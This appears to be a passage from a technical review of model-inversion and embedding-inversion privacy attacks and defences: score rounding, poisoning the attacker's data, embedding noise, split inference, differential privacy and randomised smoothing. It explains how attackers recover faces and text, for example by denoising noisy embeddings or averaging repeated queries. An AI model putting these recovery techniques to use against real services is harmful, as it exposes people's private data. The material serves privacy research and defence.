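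The test should also use people who are absent from the decoder's training data. Holding back some photographs of each person isn't enough, because the decoder can learn the person's face from the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier on 100 people and their decoder on 100 different people. For text, the equivalent is to remove near-copies of the test passages from the training data and to test with names that don't appear there.

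### What each score misses

Suppose a hospital stores an embedding of the message "Anna Berg missed her chemotherapy appointment on Tuesday because of a fever". The table scores two possible reconstructions:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Lund missed her chemotherapy appointment on Tuesday because of a fever | No | 83% | 81 |
| Anna Berg fever Tuesday chemotherapy | No | 59% | 0 |

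The first reconstruction scores much higher even though it names the wrong patient. The second identifies the patient and the treatment but has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the original. Token F1 gives "Berg" and "of" the same weight, and both reconstructions score zero on exact match. A study of medical privacy therefore needs to count recovered names, diagnoses and dates separately.

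Comparing the embeddings of the two texts can be even more misleading. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ZSinvert on noised embeddings from GTE-base, an open embedding model. Its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, higher than the 0.92 that vec2text reached on embeddings without noise. But their BLEU score was 1, compared with 44 for vec2text. ZSinvert searches for text with a similar embedding, so a high similarity shows mainly that the search worked.

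Image scores have similar gaps. Pixel error penalises a face that is recognisable but shifted. Perceptual similarity tolerates small shifts, but it can also be high for a stranger with similar hair and lighting. An identity match doesn't measure leakage in the rest of the picture, such as a hospital room in the background, and the result depends on which recognition model is used.

These scores can support opposite conclusions about privacy. Zhou and colleagues measured both pixel error and the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the right class. When they tested their defence against a diffusion decoder for MNIST digits, the share of correct classes fell from 73% to 66%, which suggests better privacy, but the pixel error also fell, from 0.4275 to 0.4057, which suggests worse privacy.

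A defence can also produce a high average error and still fail to protect some people. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose an error threshold ε and report the share of reconstructions whose error is at least ε. If 95% of reconstructions meet the threshold, the faces in the other 5% are still exposed. The choice of ε still matters, because no single pixel error marks the point at which a face becomes unrecognisable.

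### Releasing fewer, rounder or more uniform scores

The simplest defences change the scores after the classifier has computed them, so its owner doesn't have to retrain it. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart proposed reducing the precision of the scores. If a service rounds to two decimal places, a score of 0.9712 becomes 0.97 and every score below 0.005 becomes 0. For a confident face classifier with 530 classes, nearly all the scores would become zero, including the small ones that decoders rely on. The most likely class stays the same unless rounding creates a tie, so accuracy barely changes, but rounding does more harm to customers who use the exact probabilities.

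The attacker's best response to rounding is to round the auxiliary scores in the same way before training, as Yang and colleagues did with truncated lists, but this cannot restore the missing digits. Rounding provides no protection if customers can recover the exact scores another way, such as by using a logit bias.

Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier defence called purification, which Yang, Shao and colleagues proposed in 2020. It processes each list of scores further to make the lists less dispersed. If purification gave every photograph of one person the same list, a decoder could draw only one face for that person, because the list would carry no information about pose or lighting. The list would still identify the person, however, and customers could no longer use the scores to tell a clear photograph from a doubtful one. As with rounding, purification needs to be tested against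 a decoder trained on the altered scores.

### Poisoning the attacker's training data

Data poisoning normally means corrupting someone's training data so that their model works badly. Zhou and colleagues use it against the attacker, who has to collect training pairs from the service. Their defence works as follows:

1. The service trains its own decoder as a stand-in for the attacker's.
2. It computes which change to this decoder's weights would make reconstructions of the private photographs worse.
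3. It slightly alters the scores in every reply so that training on them pushes a decoder's weights in that direction. The most likely class stays the same.

In the third step, the service maximises the cosine similarity between the gradient that would damage the decoder and the gradient that the altered pairs produce during training.

On FaceScrub, the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the right person fell from 32.3% to 5.1%. The target classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.8%, and the altered lists differed from the originals by an average distance of only 0.0034. Zhou and colleagues compared this with MID, a defence that retrains the target classifier to reduce the mutual information between photographs and scores. MID reduced the share to 25.6% and lowered the target classifier's accuracy to 93.9%.

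The protection depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the attacker's decoder. When the attacker's decoder had six layers instead of the stand-in's five, 20.5% of reconstructions still matched the right person, compared with 33.7% without the defence. An attacker can easily add a layer, so 20.5% is a better guide to the protection than 5.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One added random noise to the altered scores, and another applied the softmax function to them again. Both did worse than an attacker who used the altered scores directly. This is weak evidence of robustness, because both operations damage the scores further and are implausible ways to repair them. A stronger attacker could query the same photograph several times and average the returned scores. Each alteration starts from random values, so averaging might remove part of it.

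Some of the defence's benefit may not depend on choosing the alterations carefully. On MNIST, the defence reduced the share of correctly classified reconstructions from 94.8% to 74.7%. In the noise test, the attacker's tiny random noise then reduced it to 44.8%, a larger drop than the defence had caused. The decoder was evidently very sensitive to small changes of any kind, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare their alterations with random noise of the same size.

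Computing the alterations takes 3.7 milliseconds per query on MNIST, about ten times as long as the prediction. A faster version trains a network to produce them in 0.34 milliseconds, but it gives almost no protection. With this version, 79.9% of reconstructions in the experiment had the right class, compared with 80.1% without a defence.

### Adding noise to embeddings

A common defence for embeddings is to add independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (usually 0.01), to each number in the embedding. Wang and colleagues cite results by Morris and colleagues showing that this noise severely weakens vec2text but has little effect on search.

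Vec2text is vulnerable to noise because its corrector relies on the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of its current guess. If the attacker gets both from a service that adds noise, both are noisy. With 768 numbers per embedding and σ = 0.01, each noise vector has a typical length of 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, and the difference between two independent noise vectors has a typical length of 0.39. As the guess improves, the meaningful part of the difference between the embeddings shrinks towards zero, but the noise stays at 0.39. Wang and colleagues call this the "double noise trap".

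However, the noise removes much less information than its length suggests. Suppose an attacker knows that the text is one of two candidates, whose embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.96. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. The noise is also about 0.28 long, but it is spread over 768 directions, so its standard deviation along the line between the candidates is only 0.01. The midpoint is therefore 14 standard deviations from either candidate, and the attacker would almost never choose the wrong one. To hide the difference, the standard deviation would have to be roughly as large as the distance between the candidates, which would make the noise about eight times as long as the embedding.

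An attacker can exploit the remaining information by removing some of the noise before decoding. A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean examples, but Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees a clean embedding. They train theirs with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts the error without using the clean embedding. If y is the noisy embedding, z the clean one, h the denoiser and d the number of dimensions, then on average

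‖h(y) − z‖² = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The divergence, div h(y), adds up how strongly each number in the denoiser's output responds to the corresponding number in its input. The first term on the right favours leaving the embedding unchanged, and the second penalises passing the noise through.

Suppose the clean values are single numbers with an average square of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. The attacker sees only the noisy numbers, whose average square is 5. If the denoiser multiplies each number by a, the estimated error is 5(a − 1)² + 2a − 1, which is lowest at a = 0.8, the same factor that someone with the clean numbers would choose.

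Wang and colleagues trained such a denoiser, then a vec2text inverter on denoised embeddings. They next trained the two together, so that the denoiser learned to preserve what the inverter needs. Finally, they trained a corrector that compares the denoised stolen embedding with the denoised embedding of each guess. The training data had up to 7 million questions, answers and web passages. The table gives results for texts from the same sources, with up to 32 tokens recovered:

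| Attack | Embeddings attacked | BLEU, GTR-base | Token F1, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean embeddings | Clean | 62.5 | 87% | 43.9 |
| Vec2text trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 13.5 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 19.2 | 58% | 12.5 |
| With a separately trained denoiser | Noisy | 36.2 | 72% | 26.9 |
| With denoiser and inverter also trained together | Noisy | 48.8 | 77% | 31.5 |

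Adding noise to the embeddings reduced BLEU by 78% against the standard GTR-base decoder, but by only 22% against the strongest decoder in the table. Retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings raised BLEU by less than six points, so testing against the retrained version would not have exposed this weakness. A defence therefore needs testing against a decoder that is retrained on defended outputs and designed with the defence in mind.

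The denoiser adds no information and removes only about 29% of the squared error for GTR-base. BLEU improves because the denoiser makes more of the information in the noisy embedding usable, in the sense defined by Xu and colleagues.

The method also worked on other kinds of text. On medical exam questions, it scored 48.7, compared with 66.9 for vec2text on clean embeddings. On news articles, which were longer, it scored 7.9, but vec2text scored only 10.2 on clean embeddings. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise without retraining the attack, BLEU on the original test texts fell from 48.8 to 39.7. They do not report exact matches or recovered names, so the results show that noisy embeddings reveal much of the wording, but not how often they identify someone.

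A real attacker could probably do better. If the service adds fresh noise to every reply, the attacker can submit their own text 100 times and average the embeddings, which reduces the noise to a tenth. The attacker could use these averages as clean examples to train the denoiser, and could also use averaging to remove most of the noise from the embeddings of guesses. Wang and colleagues accept that attackers can probably estimate clean embeddings of their own texts, but their method doesn't exploit this. A service can stop averaging from working by always adding the same noise to the embedding of a given text. That doesn't help if the embedding model is public, as GTR-base is, because the attacker can then compute clean embeddings without the service.

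### Split inference and the remaining uncertainty

In *split inference*, also called collaborative inference, a user's device and a server each run part of a network. The device sends the server activations instead of the photograph, but the photograph can often be reconstructed from them. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the device ran the first two convolutional layers of a face classifier. A decoder reconstructed new photographs from the activations with a mean squared error of 0.0011, which is a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range.

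Xia and colleagues relate the lowest possible error to the uncertainty about the photograph x that remains after someone sees the activations z. If ξ is the lowest mean squared error that any attack can achieve and d is the number of pixel values, then

ξ ≥ exp(2H(x | z) / d) / (2πe)

The proof combines two facts. First, the expected pre-image has the lowest squared error, which equals the remaining variance. Second, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so the remaining entropy can be large only if the remaining variance is also large.

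If a single pixel is still equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, its entropy is ln 1 = 0 and the bound is 1/(2πe), or about 0.059. The lowest possible error is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the bound is correct but not exact.

To raise the remaining entropy, Xia and colleagues add noise to the activations and train the network to group them into tight clusters. Suppose activations are single numbers, and those in one cluster have variance s² before noise of variance n² is added. The cluster then contributes

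½ · ln((s² + n²) / n²)

to an upper limit on how much information about the photograph gets through the noise. If s² is three times n², the contribution is 0.69 nats. If training reduces s² until it equals n², the contribution falls to 0.35 nats. The training loss penalises this quantity and a term for the number and size of the clusters. Photographs in the same cluster become harder to tell apart, while the distance between clusters still lets the server classify them.

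The method, called conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), can be added to other defences. Xia and colleagues tested it against a decoder with about 710,000 weights, which they retrained for each defended network with full access to the device's part of the network and to the training photographs. The table gives results for new FaceScrub photographs. The "bottleneck" is a narrow layer that limits how much the device sends. Noise-ARL adds noise and trains the network against a simulated attacker.

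| Defence | Classifier accuracy | Mean squared error | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 0.0011 | 3% |
| Bottleneck | 85.1% | 0.0025 | 5% |
| Bottleneck with CEM | 85.0% | 0.0035 | 6% |
| Noise-ARL | 80.1% | 0.0155 | 12% |
| Noise-ARL with CEM | 80.3% | 0.0211 | 15% |

Across seven defences, adding CEM raised the squared error on new photographs by an average of 40% on FaceScrub and 13% on CIFAR-10, with almost no change in accuracy. The visible effect is smaller than these percentages, because a 40% rise in squared error is only an 18% rise in typical pixel error. In the last row, Noise-ARL provides most of the protection and causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

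Xia and colleagues also report SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical pictures. CEM lowered the average SSIM on FaceScrub from 0.794 to 0.752. They did not test whether a face-recognition system could still identify the people, so the practical gain in privacy is unclear. Running one more layer on the device protected photographs considerably better without reducing accuracy, but the device has to do more computation.

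The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum reconstruction error for these networks, because computing the bound requires H(x), the entropy of all photographs, which nobody knows. Xia and colleagues replace H(x) with a constant, so their measure can rank networks but can't guarantee a minimum error for any of them. The errors in the table aren't guarantees either, because a better decoder might achieve lower ones. Nash and colleagues' mutual-information bound gives a minimum for the information an output contains, whereas a guarantee would require a maximum.

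Even a known bound on average pixel error would not ensure that a person is unrecognisable, because the average error can be high when a photograph's background is completely uncertain but the face is clear. CEM's benefit may also not extend to class reconstruction, since Torp and colleagues found that non-robust features can prevent such reconstruction without reducing how much the model depends on its training data.

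### What formal guarantees promise

A formal guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only for the information and the attacker that it describes. The best known is *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's record can affect a result. In training, the result is the model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the training method and S any set of possible models. The method is differentially private if

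P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the gradients.

Training a model with differential privacy does not hide the queries users later send it. If a hospital trains a classifier this way and a new patient submits a scan, the guarantee does not cover that scan because it was not in the training data. The classifier still computes its scores from the scan, and a decoder can use those scores to try to reconstruct the image.

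Noise on the output can protect the query itself. In *randomised response*, a service returns the predicted label with probability p and a random other label otherwise. With 1,000 classes and p = 0.95, each wrong label has probability 0.05/999, so the probabilities of a given label for two different inputs can differ by a factor of up to about 19,000. This corresponds to an ε of 9.9, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. A smaller ε requires more wrong answers, and if the service draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can find the predicted label by repeating the query and counting the answers.

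*Fisher information* measures how strongly the distribution of a noisy output changes when the input changes slightly. Maeng, Guo and colleagues use it to bound reconstruction error in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*. For example, if the output for an input x is 2x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the Fisher information is 2² / 0.1², or 400. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, any unbiased estimate of x then has an expected squared error of at least 1/400, or 0.0025.

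An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average for every possible x. Decoders are rarely unbiased because their prior pulls their estimates towards common inputs. An attacker who knows that x follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.01 can reduce the average error to 1 / (400 + 100), or 0.002. A version of the bound called the van Trees inequality covers such attackers by including the information in the prior, so its reliability depends on the defender's assumption about what attackers already know.

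*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified robustness to protect queries to services that return only a label. For each query, the service adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the probability of that label is at least p_A, and the probability of every other label is at most p_B, then every input within a distance

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

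gets the same label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The label cannot tell an attacker which of these inputs the user submitted. The service estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the certificate can fail with a small probability α. An attacker choosing between the real input and one of its neighbours is right at most 50% of the time plus α/2.

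The certified neighbourhood can be very small. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.064. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 64 by 64 greyscale picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, alters each pixel by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The certificate therefore hides which of several visually identical photographs the user submitted, but it does not hide the face, and the label may still identify the person.

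In practice, smoothing protected more than the certificate promises. *Robust Privacy* tested it on a face classifier with 1,000 classes against Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack, which relies on small changes to a picture:

| Defence | Classifier accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Randomised response, p = 0.95 | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
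| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |

Smoothing had the best balance of accuracy and protection, but it required running the classifier 100 times for each query. Training with DP-SGD noise reduced the attack's success, but the models' ε values were between about 3 million and 115 million, so their formal privacy guarantee was meaningless.

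The low success rates under smoothing were measured against one attack, run with its recommended settings, and the certificate doesn't guarantee similar rates for other attacks. An attacker might adapt by changing the picture by more than the certified distance. *Robust Privacy* also found that smoothing does not prevent an attacker from collecting many labels and training a copy of the classifier. The attacker could then use the copy to search for faces, since it has no smoothing and gives full access to scores and gradients.
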